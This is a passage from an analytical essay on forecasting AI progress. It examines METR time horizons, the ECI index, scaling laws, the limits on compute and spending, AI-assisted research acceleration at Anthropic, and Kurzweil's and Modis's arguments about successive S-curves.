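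The second and third of these are facts about AI models that could have been different. If the leading models had stopped improving for a year, both the raw score and the horizon would have gone flat. The time humans need for a task also predicts its difficulty for AI fairly well. It accounts for 83% of the variation in average success across METR's tasks, though only about half when the shortest tasks are left out.

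The horizon would still double if the tasks were not spread logarithmically. If METR had spaced its tasks evenly from zero to 30 hours, and each model solved every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, models with horizons of one, two, four and eight hours would score 3%, 7%, 13% and 27%. The raw score would grow exponentially, and the horizons would not change. The raw score looks linear because the actual tasks are spread logarithmically.

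The choice of tasks affects how much each success counts. METR's older suite had 170 tasks, so if they all counted equally, one more success would lengthen the time horizon by about 7%. But only 14 of those tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that the leading models' horizons crossed in 2025. That range spans two doublings, so each success within it lengthened the horizon by about 10%. METR also publishes the topics of its tasks, so a company could train for them, deliberately or not.

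### Human time as a unit

A better version of the objection is about the unit. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon to express what AI can do in terms of what humans can do. But the time a person needs may itself be an exponential function of difficulty:

time = 2^(difficulty − ability)

Psychologists who study response times on tests often use a model in which a more able person is faster by a constant factor. A mathematics student might take an hour to answer an exam question that would take an outsider weeks of reading, but hardly anyone would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If such a model is right for AI, a steady rise in ability produces an exponential rise in the time horizon, and the logarithm of the horizon is a more natural measure of ability than the horizon itself.

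Treating the horizon itself as capability implies, strangely, that one routine upgrade added more capability than all previous progress in AI. On the newer suite, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of just under five hours, and its immediate successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 12 hours.

Another METR comment suggests a reason for the exponential relationship. People naturally think of a complicated task as several simpler ones. Getting groceries, for example, means driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If every task consists of three tasks from the level below, each level takes three times as long as the last. This account is plausible, but it supports most of the critics' argument, because complexity rises by one level each time the task length triples.

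Unlike an ECI point, which has no meaning outside the index, an hour of human work means something by itself. Employers pay for it, and a two-hour task costs them twice as much as a one-hour task. Measuring in human time also let METR connect its tests. According to Second Thoughts, no single benchmark was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so METR joined three by timing people on all of them.

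A model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as useful. The METR commenter guessed that a doubling might speed up long projects by a factor of only about 1.2. The user would step in half as often, but would need longer each time because there would be twice as much unfamiliar code to understand.

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis reject human time as a unit altogether, arguing that it depends on too many things to track difficulty. They point out that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade. They also think one could assemble two reasonable sets of simple tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would succeed half the time on both. They conclude that the graph is useless for prediction.

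The example supports a weaker conclusion than that. The two sets differ by a factor of 40, or 5.3 doublings, which is a strong objection to the claim that GPT-4 had a horizon of exactly four minutes. But a constant factor doesn't affect the doubling time, so to undermine the trend, Marcus and Davis would have to show that the factor changes from one generation of models to the next. They have a stronger case when they say that the graph can't be used to predict when AI will manage a particular task.

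Witkin points out that METR rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as unclear feedback, and that no model in the 2025 paper solved more than 30% of the messier half. A low score on messy tasks doesn't show how fast models are improving. Witkin also checked 35 of the task families in METR's suite and found that 11 had public solutions. This could distort the trend more, because newer models may have memorised more of those solutions than older ones had.

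### An index with no natural unit

The ECI's zero and unit are arbitrary, although it looks like a safer measure because nobody claims that a point on it equals a length of time. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on the original version and about 150 on the published one. A year's progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured (0.55 units) is 21% of GPT-5's score on the original scale but 10% of its score on the published scale, so neither percentage is meaningful. Changing the zero and the unit does not affect whether the trend is a straight line.

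It doesn't survive a change that stretches some parts of the scale more than others, and the scores can't rule such a change out. Take the formula behind the index and replace capability C with K = e^C and difficulty D with E = e^D. The same formula then reads

score = K^α / (K^α + E^α)

Replacing the capability score C with K = e^C leaves the predicted score of every model on every benchmark unchanged. But when C rises by 0.55 a year, K is multiplied by e^0.55, or 1.73, each year and so doubles every 15 months. "AI capability is growing linearly" and "AI capability is growing exponentially" therefore both correctly describe this fit. Steady improvement in chess can likewise be described in points or in odds, because a player's rating rises by 400 points when the odds of beating any given opponent rise tenfold.

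A harder problem is that the ECI assumes every benchmark follows a logistic curve that varies in width but not in basic shape. Real benchmarks fit this assumption only roughly. If each benchmark's curve could have a different shape, the scores would determine little more than the order of the models, and the distances between them would be a matter of convention.

A change in benchmarks could affect the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. Around then, testers introduced many new benchmarks for mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the tasks reasoning models were built for. These benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's suite has a similar transition from quick single-step tasks to longer projects, and raw scores started to rise faster after the leading models had passed it. The ECI and the time horizon may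 therefore share a distortion, which would make their agreement about 2024 weaker evidence that progress sped up.

Epoch AI checked whether the break it found also appeared in other series. Progress also sped up on a set of mathematics benchmarks and in its own time horizons, but not on WeirdML, a single test of machine-learning problems. That fits the idea that the break is a distortion, since WeirdML separates models less sharply than the newer tests. But one benchmark is too little evidence to dismiss the break.

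### Which forecasts survive a change of scale

The next table sorts some common claims by whether they would still hold on a different vertical scale that keeps the models in the same order.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is more capable than GPT-5 | Yes |
| This curve reaches a fixed level in March 2027 | Yes, if one converts the curve and the level too |
| One company is four months ahead of another | Yes, because months are on the horizontal axis |
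| Opus 4.6 is four times as capable as GPT-5 | No |
| Progress is exponential | No |
| Progress is twice as fast as before | Only if the scales differ just in zero and unit |

METR's estimate for Anthropic belongs in the last row. thezvi interprets the 1.9-fold rise in the slope of the company's index as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before. But if each point above the October 2025 level represented about half as much ability as each point below it, progress would not have sped up. We can't tell from the scores whether this is the case.

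The date when a curve crosses a threshold doesn't depend on the axis scale, but extending a straight line produces a different curve on each scale. On a logarithmic axis, the line from GPT-5 (three hours) through Opus 4.6 (12 hours) reaches 167 hours in January 2027. On a linear axis, the line gains nine hours every 182 days and reaches that level in September 2034.

Past data can settle whether to extrapolate the time horizon in hours or its logarithm. Extended backwards, the straight line in hours reaches zero in June 2025, when models already had horizons of well over an hour. The logarithmic line fits seven years of models tolerably well. This is a good practical reason to extrapolate the logarithm, whether or not capability "really" grows exponentially. It also means that someone who thinks the ECI is the truer picture of AI progress can't use its gentle slope to argue for a late date,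 because at five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, the ECI line and the logarithmic line give the same forecast.

### The same tasks inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026, Naam converted the ECI scores of current models into 80% time horizons and compared them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how often AI succeeds at real research tasks their own staff give it. The company figures correspond to an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The horizons based on benchmarks were almost nine hours and about six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

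According to Naam, METR's chart shows an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring. That is already 15 times the OpenAI figure, so the conversion isn't the main source of the gap.

OpenAI's numbers come from real use, which has drawbacks. For the first report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier reviewed researchers' sessions, judged whether the agent had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI excluded sessions with an unclear outcome. A session could count as a success even if a human had helped, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention.

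The November update, also called *Research acceleration*, reports how often agents finish tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the gain may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Those changes could exaggerate progress if researchers learned what agents are good at, or hide some of it if they started to trust agents with harder work.

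Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards because some requests are ambiguous or impossible and the agents' tools sometimes fail. Without this adjustment, the gap would be even larger. Google released its data with Gemini 4 Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that Google's AI research has not significantly accelerated end to end, though AI is automating some components.

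There are good reasons to expect a gap in level. An expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast as the newcomers whose work METR times. If the companies' estimates assume such experts, that could explain a factor of ten, leaving only a factor of three or four. Lee lists other differences: tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, their goals shift, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

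Performance levels differ a lot between types of task, even within one company. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. METR found that levels also varied across fields in 2025, when it estimated horizons from nine other benchmarks. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where an AI operates a computer through its screen than on software and reasoning tasks, but they were growing at similar rates.

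### A gap in level or a gap in slope

If benchmark horizons are longer than horizons at work by a constant factor, the forecast date moves later by one doubling time for each factor of two.

| Gap | Doublings | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 33-fold | 5.0 | 20 months | 35 months |
| 41-fold | 5.4 | 21 months | 38 months |
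| 100-fold | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |

At the recent pace, a 33-fold gap postpones the forecast by less than two years. Naam acknowledges this, noting that even a 100-fold difference is only about seven doublings. His more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The tasks in the two ranges can be treated as taking 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, the midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale. Drawing METR's logistic curve through the two rates for each month then gives the horizons.

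| Chance of success | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same success rates give a trend nearly as steep as METR's for the 50% horizon and a very slow one for the 80% horizon. Success rates rose proportionally more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success against task length and left the 80% horizon almost unchanged. Witkin notes that on METR's own tasks, the two horizons have improved at similar rates.

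The 80% row is much less reliable than the 50% row. Both of its horizons are far shorter than the shortest task in the data, so they depend on the curve having the right shape in that range. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, because he used more of OpenAI's data and adjusted it. Horizons at high success levels are also very sensitive to bad requests. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the October curve, that alone makes the 80% horizon look nearly three times too short and the 50% horizon 1.4 times too short.

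Naam may therefore be right that reliable performance at OpenAI is improving slowly, but the published rates don't show that progress in general is slower there than on benchmarks. The difference in doubling time affects forecasts far more than the 33-fold gap does. Going from 16 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes 9.3 doublings, which would take just under four years at five months per doubling and more than 14 years at 19 months. Google has published figures for only one period, and Naam complains that Anthropic has released nothing comparable, so for now forecasters have only a few months of OpenAI data for choosing between those rates.

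## Exponentially rising inputs behind steady gains

AI models improve because companies spend more on chips, electricity, data and staff, and because researchers find ways to get more out of these inputs. Forecasters plot this progress against time, which critics say hides its causes. Companies have had to multiply their inputs every year to keep the line straight, so the line can stay straight only while they keep doing so.

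Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) calls it a tautology that exponential growth in inputs gets exponentially harder to sustain and "quickly becomes impossible". The essay adds that investment showed no sign of slowing in November 2025.

In the simplest case, the slope of the line is a product:

gain per year = (gain per doubling of inputs) × (doublings of inputs per year)

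The slope of the chart is the gain from each doubling of inputs multiplied by the number of doublings per year, and the chart doesn't show the two separately. If companies go from doubling their inputs twice a year to once a year, the slope halves, even though each doubling produces the same gain as before.

### What a steady gain costs under a scaling law

Scaling laws are the best-known estimates of what a doubling of compute buys. A common form is

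L = E + A · C^(−a)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text, and C is now training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, A · C^(−a), is the reducible error, and the exponent a determines how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute.

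Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported an exponent of about 0.05 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They did not fit a separate E, so they treated the whole loss as reducible. Halving it would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. If compute quadruples every year, that takes ten years. The loss falls by just under 7% a year, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic plot, but each year's fall requires four times as much compute as the one before.

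Later work has replaced that exponent. In 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Their formula has an explicit E of 1.69 and implies an exponent of about 0.15, so halving the reducible error takes about 90 times as much compute. Researchers at Epoch AI later found a mistake in one of the fits, and correcting it lowers the multiple to about 50.

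Most of the drop from a million to 50 comes from the newer formulas halving only the reducible part of the loss, not from compute becoming more productive. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent, doubling the compute for a model with a loss of 2.0, of which 1.69 is irreducible, cuts the reducible part by 10% but the total by only 1.6%.

These formulas also cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, and into letting models reason for longer before they answer.

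thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published the history of its pretraining perplexity and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity is e^L, so the series tracks the left side of the formula. Outsiders would need a matching series for compute to work out how much compute each improvement required.

### Ord's argument about poor returns

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used the million-fold figure in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He pointed out that the scaling-law graphs AI companies often present as proof that scaling works also show terrible returns, since each modest improvement requires multiplying compute enormously. The paradox is that scaling has nevertheless produced models that people find far more useful than earlier ones.

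One reply is that loss is a poor measure of usefulness. A small reduction in prediction error may let a model finish a program it would otherwise have lost track of. The returns look much better when measured in human working time. In METR's long-run trend, the time horizon grows 3.6-fold per year, and training compute grew about fourfold per year over much of the same period. Each doubling of the horizon therefore came with about 1.1 doublings of compute. Better algorithms also contributed, so compute alone would have achieved less, but this is still far from needing a million times more compute for a factor-of-two improvement.

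This weakens the claim that returns are poor, but the gains still depend on inputs. Even if the horizon grows in proportion to compute, ten more doublings of the horizon require about a thousand times as much compute.

Ord makes a separate argument about cost in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* METR's chart shows the length of the tasks a model can do, but not what each attempt costs. The cost of hiring a person grows in proportion to the length of the task. If an agent's cost grows faster than that, the agent may be able to do a long task and still be a bad substitute for a person. Ord found tentative evidence in METR's data that the cost per hour of human work replaced was rising among the leading models.

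Suppose the time horizon doubles three times a year and the cost of a run at that horizon doubles four times. The cost per hour of equivalent human work then doubles once a year. An agent that costs a tenth of a person's wage today would cost as much as the person in a little over three years. From then on, the horizon on the chart would be longer than the tasks anyone would pay an AI to do.

Defenders of extrapolation can answer that the first model to reach a given level is expensive, and that later models do the same work for less. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. In METR's 2025 paper, most successful runs also cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. Ord's argument is therefore stronger as a reason to expect the economic effects of a long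 horizon to be delayed than as a reason to expect the horizon itself to stop growing.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

Epoch AI estimates that training compute doubles every six months, a figure cited by Windows on Theory. The total supply of compute has grown even faster. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity rose 1,000-fold between the start of 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, or about fivefold a year.

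Some of that growth came from using up existing resources. Before ChatGPT, the industry was making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and chip factories could switch to AI designs quickly. Huge amounts of digital text were also available. Second Thoughts predicts that some of these advantages will run out. For instance, chipmakers could increase the supply of AI chips eightfold by raising AI's share of their advanced production from 10% to 80%, but they couldn't repeat that increase.

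Money is also a constraint. A cutting-edge model now costs several billion dollars to develop, and according to Second Thoughts, only five companies have been able to spend that much. Economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that the nominal output of the whole American AI sector was about $250 billion in 2025, as summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026).

If an input is now at level x, has a limit at X and grows by a factor g each year, the number of years left is

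n = ln(X/x) / ln g

The next table applies this to a training run with an assumed starting cost of $5 billion and power draw of one gigawatt. The growth rates, 2.4-fold a year for cost and 2.2-fold for power, are close to estimates that Epoch AI published in 2024 and 2025. World output is about $120 trillion a year, and the United States uses roughly 500 gigawatts of electricity on average.

| Limit on a single training run | Multiple of the starting value | Years left |
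|---|---|---|
| $120 billion (0.1% of world output) | 24 | 3.6 |
| $1.2 trillion (1% of world output) | 240 | 6.3 |
| $120 trillion (all world output) | 24,000 | 11.5 |
| 5 gigawatts | 5 | 2.0 |
| 50 gigawatts (a tenth of US electricity use) | 50 | 5.0 |
| 500 gigawatts (all US electricity use) | 500 | 7.9 |

A tenfold error in the estimated spending limit changes the date when spending would reach it by less than three years. This makes the input objection much more informative than the general claim that all exponentials end. The ceiling on AI capability is unknown, but nobody expects a company to spend a tenth of world output on one model, so spending very probably can't keep growing at its current rate until the late 2030s. However, the table gives no reason to expect a slowdown next year.

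The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* uses the same point to narrow down the possible futures. It argues that if the time horizon has been growing tenfold a year, at least one of three things must be true: models will max out METR's and Epoch AI's tests without amounting to general AI, the pace will slow a lot in 2026 or 2027, or general AI will arrive in the late 2020s. According to the post, some people inside the AI companies used to have forecasts with two peaks, in which general AI would come either during the rapid build-up of chips, which could last only a few more years, or considerably later.

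### Forecasts that start from the inputs

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University made an early forecast of this kind in *AI and Compute* (2022). They calculated the cost of continuing a trend that OpenAI had published in 2018, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months. Before the end of the decade, the largest training run would have cost as much as annual US GDP. They concluded that the trend would break soon and that progress would have to rely more on better algorithms.

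The critics were right that compute couldn't keep doubling every 3.4 months. That is more than elevenfold growth a year, compared with fourfold at a doubling time of six months. But growth in compute slowed to a rate that companies could afford, and models kept improving quickly. Evidence that inputs can't keep growing at one rate may therefore be little evidence against a somewhat slower rate.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030.

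| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 |
| Chip production | 9 × 10^29 |
| Training data | 2 × 10^30 |
| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10^31 |

Power was the tightest of the four limits, and even it allowed a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. The loosest limit is 150 times as high as the tightest, a gap that compute would close in 3.6 years at fourfold annual growth. All four estimates are very uncertain, and they describe what is technically feasible rather than what investors will pay for. A follow-up in 2025 again found that the trend could continue to 2030, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

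Whitfill, Snodin and Becker convert slower compute growth into later dates for capabilities in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that algorithms improve because companies spend compute on research. In a simplified version, with c for the growth rate of compute and s for that of algorithmic efficiency,

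growth rate of the horizon = α · (c + s), with s = k · c

so the growth rate is α(1 + k)c, which is proportional to c. If compute grows half as fast, the doubling time of the horizon becomes twice as long. Whitfill and colleagues put OpenAI's own compute projections into their model and found that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability could arrive seven years later than on the straight line.

Such a long delay depends heavily on the assumption that algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every four months, while compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Suppose spending then stops growing, so that compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, through better chips. The table shows how long the horizon would take to reach 2,000 hours, about one working year.

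| What happens | If spending stalls now | If it stalls in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 23 months | 23 months |
| Compute slows, algorithms keep their pace | 39 months | 30 months |
| Both slow in proportion | 93 months | 56 months |

In the last row, a stall that starts today adds almost six years, or 16 months if algorithms keep improving at the old pace. A later stall adds less, because a further year of growth would complete three of the 5.6 doublings.

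Whitfill and colleagues base the link between compute and algorithms partly on the fact that compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. This is weak evidence, since two quantities that grow steadily will look proportional whether or not one drives the other. Their model also assumes that AI cannot start a self-reinforcing acceleration by improving the algorithms without more compute. Anyone who expects AI to take over AI research will therefore reject the seven-year delay.

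### Efficiency, new uses for compute and AI labour

Algorithmic efficiency is the main reason a limit on compute needn't stop progress. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI production, adjusted for quality, grew by over 2,000% a year in 2024 and 2025, or more than 21-fold. They attribute this growth to more data centres, better chips and, most of all, better algorithms. If American computing capacity grew about fivefold a year, like the world's, algorithms would account for the remaining factor of about four.

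Ho and colleagues also estimated algorithmic progress from their capability scores. Their rates were higher than those in earlier studies, but broadly consistent with them. The gains may still depend on compute, because researchers usually discover efficient methods by running many experiments, and some methods help only at large scale.

Companies have also found new ways to use compute. Epoch AI notes that three changes occurred within a few months of each other, around the time of the acceleration it found: heavier use of reinforcement learning, more compute used when answering, and models that write out their reasoning. WeirdML, the one test on which it saw no acceleration, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions.

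A new use for compute can grow much faster than total compute, but only while it is small. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a training budget and grows tenfold a year while the budget stays fixed, it reaches half the budget in 1.7 years. After that it can't grow much faster than the budget. Ord makes a similar argument in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), warning that reinforcement learning is close to using up this easy room for growth. For the straight line to continue, researchers would then need another new use for compute, or more compute.

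AI labour is different because its own output can increase it, through the feedback loops behind recursive self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) models these loops and shows that the acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each one. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

Suppose a loop has two links, where 10% more capability raises research output by 5%, and 10% more research output raises capability by 8%. The elasticities are 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.4. An initial capability gain of 10% then produces another 4%, which produces 1.6%, and so on, for a total of almost 17%. With a product of 0.8, the same initial gain would lead to a total of 50%. With a product above 1, each round would be bigger than the last, and the acceleration would sustain itself.

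Wu roughly calculates from existing data that the loops aren't strong enough for that yet but seem to be getting stronger. Wu also separates narrow from broad capabilities, since an AI could get better at benchmarks for AI research without getting much better at other valuable work.

The size of the labour effect is hard to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

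Thomas Kwa of METR tried to convert the eightfold figure into research output (Kwa 2026). Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, applied several standard economic models, and found that in all of them coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Other people at METR disagree. In the textbook Cobb-Douglas model, where coding contributes a share s of research, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^s, which is 2 if s is one third and 2.8 if s is one half. But if half of the code now merged is padding, these figures fall to 1.6 and 2.

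Staff surveys give much larger numbers. According to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the answers very weak evidence, since respondents put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises an earlier survey for similar reasons and asks Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it.

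The 12-fold figure could be compatible with progress that is only twice as fast. If the pace of progress is proportional to labour raised to a power, that power would have to be about 0.28, so doubling the effective workforce would speed up progress by about 21%. A shortage of compute for experiments could produce returns that low. But it seems more likely that part of the gap exists because the staff exaggerated.

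### What caused Anthropic's acceleration

The near-doubling of Anthropic's pace since October 2025 should be a good test of these explanations. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but warns that this figure is very uncertain. According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano conclude instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

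The two positions are partly compatible. METR's firm claim is about training compute, but a company can also speed up by hiring more researchers, buying more data or giving its staff more compute for experiments. Any of these could raise spending while training compute keeps growing at its old rate. The remaining disagreement is over METR's 80% figure, which leaves only a fifth of the acceleration for all these other causes.

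METR had good data for making that estimate. thezvi quotes its list, which includes headcount, training compute in many areas, past gains in algorithmic efficiency and about 15 interviews with key staff. But AP reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements, and because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders can't check whether METR separated AI's contribution from that of a bigger research budget.

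METR's own account of the timing gives some support to Imas and Garicano. Its 80% figure applies to October 2026, and it thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Claude Mythos Preview is a good example of progress from other causes. The LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's statement that it interviewed the people behind the model's advances and confirmed that they had worked without significant help from AI. The post also quotes a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that Anthropic used around 10^27 operations to train the model.

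Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, likewise suspected that the jump at Mythos might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic couldn't sustain. METR's finding is evidence against this explanation for the whole year, but one model could still have had a large increase early and later models smaller ones.

Even on METR's figures, AI isn't responsible for most of Anthropic's progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72, which is 38% of the total. If the true speed-up is 1.3, AI's share is 18%, and if it is 3, the share is 53%. These estimates assume that the contributions add together. The rest of the progress comes from the old sources, including training compute, so a spending freeze would probably slow Anthropic down even if AI caused nearly all of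 the recent acceleration.

If METR is right, though, Whitfill and colleagues' strict proportionality has already failed at one company, whose pace of progress nearly doubled even though its training compute grew no faster than before. They could reply that the company's compute for experiments did grow faster. Imas and Garicano would then be right about the cause, and the faster pace would last only as long as the spending behind it could keep growing.

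METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks in compute, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, since its view changed several times as more information came in. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and an author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (reply reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. Yearly figures for staff and experiment compute would do much to settle the dispute, but McCandlish has defended withholding details of what drives the speed-up, because they could help rivals go faster.

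## Whether successive S-curves can sustain an exponential

People who extend straight lines usually accept that every method of improving a technology eventually reaches its limits, but they argue that engineers then switch to a new method. Each method follows its own S-curve, but the envelope, the line along the top of all the curves, can stay exponential for much longer than any one of them.

### Kurzweil's five ways to build a computer

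The best-known version of this defence is *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The machines used five methods of computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the essay, so the envelope grew faster than an exponential.

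Kurzweil agreed that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is only an S-curve, and expected it to end by 2019. He thought that three-dimensional circuits would then take over, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. He expected such successors to keep coming because each generation of computers helps engineers design the next, and because spending on computers grows too. His model has two equations, where V is computing power per dollar, W is knowledge of how to build computers and N is spending:

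V = c1 · W and dW/dt = c2 · N · V

If spending is constant, knowledge and power grow exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, so does the growth rate of power (V), and the curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic plot. (The solution printed in the essay mistakenly has t² in the exponent, but it bends upwards too.) The model has no ceilings, because knowledge always turns into power at the same rate. It therefore assumes that a new method will always be ready, which sceptics dispute.

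Kurzweil forecast that by about 2023, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. Nvidia's best consumer graphics card at the start of that year offered between 50 and 400 times less per $1,000, depending on how precise the arithmetic has to be. At one doubling a year, that is six to nine years behind his forecast. New methods did arrive, mainly chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel, but not fast enough to meet it.

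### Modis's larger S-curve

Modis, the physicist who fitted thousands of S-curves, reviewed Kurzweil's later book in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He complained that Kurzweil criticises people for extending straight lines on ordinary graph paper and then does the same on logarithmic paper. He also pointed out that speed per dollar combines two trends, rising performance and falling cost. If both follow S-curves, a forecaster should fit each separately before dividing performance by cost, and the ratio may grow more slowly than an exponential.

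In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis replied to the envelope argument by claiming that a series of S-curves adds up to a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the spread of Italian railways, which came in three. These examples support a ceiling where the total is clearly limited, as it is by the number of stable elements or the size of Italy, but it isn't obvious that computing has a limit anywhere near its present level.

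In Modis's larger curve, the small curves last longest around the midpoint and get shorter towards the end. He calculates that if new products replace old ones about three times as often as they used to, the technology has used up about 87% of its potential. Kurzweil treats the same shortening as evidence that progress is speeding up. The frequency of new methods isn't enough to decide between these interpretations, because it also matters how much each method adds.

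Modis's predicted ceilings have been too low. He wrote in 2012 that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but well over 90% of American adults are now online. He also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before it levelled off. The newest chip on his graph, Intel's Poulson, had 3.1 billion, so his limit was about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023, though much of that chip is a graphics processor.

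### How often new methods must arrive

Suppose that several methods each multiply a technology's performance y by a factor of their own:

y = F1 · F2 · … · Fn

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log2 y = log2 F1 + log2 F2 + … + log2 Fn

Each method multiplies the total by a factor that is 1 until people start to use the method, then rises to a maximum and stays there. On a logarithmic axis, the slope of the total is therefore the sum of the slopes of the factors that are still rising.

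If each method eventually adds g doublings and a new one arrives every A months, then in the long run

doubling time = A / g

If a new method arrives every A months and adds g doublings over the D months it takes to mature, then on average D/A methods are maturing at once. Each adds g/D doublings a month, so together they add g/A doublings a month, whatever the value of D. To keep a quantity doubling every four months, researchers need a new method every two years that multiplies it by 64, or a new method every four months that doubles it.

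The envelope stays straight only while g/A, the average rate of gain on the log plot, stays constant. New methods can add less than the old ones if they arrive more often. Kurzweil's upward bend requires g/A to keep rising. On Modis's larger S-curve, new methods eventually add too little for their greater frequency to compensate, so g/A falls.

If methods come one at a time and each starts when the last one matures, a one-year delay stops growth for a year. Even if growth then resumes at its old rate, a quantity that had been doubling every four months will remain at one-eighth of what the old trend would have given. If growth normally comes from four equal methods at once and one fails to appear, growth slows by only a quarter.

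When a new method replaces the old one instead of multiplying its effect, as jet engines replaced propellers in fast aircraft, the record follows whichever method is best at the time. To sustain the exponential, each new ceiling then has to be higher than the last by a large enough factor.

### What happens when nobody finds new methods

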